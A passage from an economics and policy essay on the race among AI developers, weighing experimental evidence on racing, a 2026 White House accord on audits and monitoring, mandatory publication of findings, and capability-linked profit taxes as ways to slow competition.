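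The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. After choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival, players chose Unsafe slightly more often when their lead was larger. The evidence that players copied a rival's unsafe choice was stronger and held up with or without first choices.

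In the experiment, a higher risk of a setback made no clear difference, but this doesn't show that a tax wouldn't work. The setback was uncertain and came at the end, while a firm would owe a tax every time it did more research. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a shared catastrophe. And companies have boards, investors and far more time to think than the players did. The experiment does support the assumption that competitors react to each other, which mutual restraint requires.

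### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Gan, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

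The accord does not limit how fast companies advance, and it sets no penalties. It leaves legislation for later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Even if they became law, the four commitments would let each company advance as fast as it liked.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not reduce what a firm gains from arriving early. Better audits could make research safer, but when safety research becomes more productive, the firms in Gan's model race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

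That conclusion depends on the assumption that each firm chooses one research share for the whole period and cannot change it after seeing what its rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change course. If auditors told each company how capable the others' unreleased models were, the accord could make pacing easier even without mentioning speed. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may never see this information.

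The regular meetings may also raise antitrust concerns. Competitors who agreed to slow down would have to show that they were not simply restricting output. A tax set by law avoids this problem because the companies do not have to agree on anything.

### Publishing every discovery

Gan finds that the race would disappear if every firm published all its capability findings immediately. Every firm would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and win the prize by doing more research. Each firm's research would also make the technology arrive sooner for all of them and add to a danger they all shared, so each would weigh the full risk of going faster against the full benefit.

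In the main example, firms would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Publication would therefore have the same effect as the corrective tax derived earlier from Gan's model, but the regulator would not have to estimate a tax rate. Neither policy would correct for the harm to everyone outside the industry.

Gan names three problems publication would have in practice. A firm that published late would have a head start until then. A firm that kept some findings private would again have a reason to race. Foreign rivals could also use whatever American firms published, which the model does not account for.

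The second problem looks the most serious. When everyone else publishes, a firm that hides one important discovery can use its rivals' work as well as its own secret. Firms are therefore most tempted to hide findings when the policy is otherwise working. Inspectors can count chips, but they may be unable to detect an idea that only a few researchers know about.

Foreign access to published research is also a problem for a national policy. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommended that companies publish all AI research under an international agreement, but it considers this less attractive for the United States alone. Its domestic proposal requires publication only of safety research, which is less ambitious but reveals much less to foreign rivals.

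### Where a tax might tip the race

Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models includes a tax, so any claim that a tax could turn racing into pacing is an inference. Their formulas suggest that the profits tax described earlier, whose rate rises with capability, could do so by reducing the growth from each advance.

If the hazard is 10 percent in the example where the threshold rises by half a unit a year, pacing would become possible once the tax reduced after-tax profit growth from 40 to 30 percent per unit. Permanent racing would stop being an equilibrium once that growth fell below 20 percent. With growth at 30 percent, a firm that raced for five years would owe about 39 percent of its profit in tax, while one that paced would owe about 22 percent.

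The government would have to keep that tax in place, because without it the firms would return to racing. At a hazard of 16 percent, untaxed firms might either race or pace. In that case, a temporary tax that reduced growth below 32 percent could be enough, provided the firms came to expect each other to pace.

A smaller tax could make an existing truce more secure. At the same 16 percent hazard, reducing growth from 40 to 38 percent would raise the longest lag at which pacing can last from 13 months to 28. A tax can also substitute for trust. In the *Racing to Ruin* example with a two-year delay, reducing growth from 50 to 40 percent lowers the upper trust threshold from 17.4 to 12.5 percent.

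Gan's racing model gives no reason to expect restraint to last after a temporary tax ends. Each firm in the model chooses one research share for the whole period, so firms cannot sustain mutual restraint by threatening to race if a rival breaks it. Without the tax, racing would again be their best choice. A government that expected restraint to last might therefore lift the tax too early. It could test this expectation by lowering the rate gradually while evaluators monitored the companies' unreleased models, and raising it again if any company sped up.
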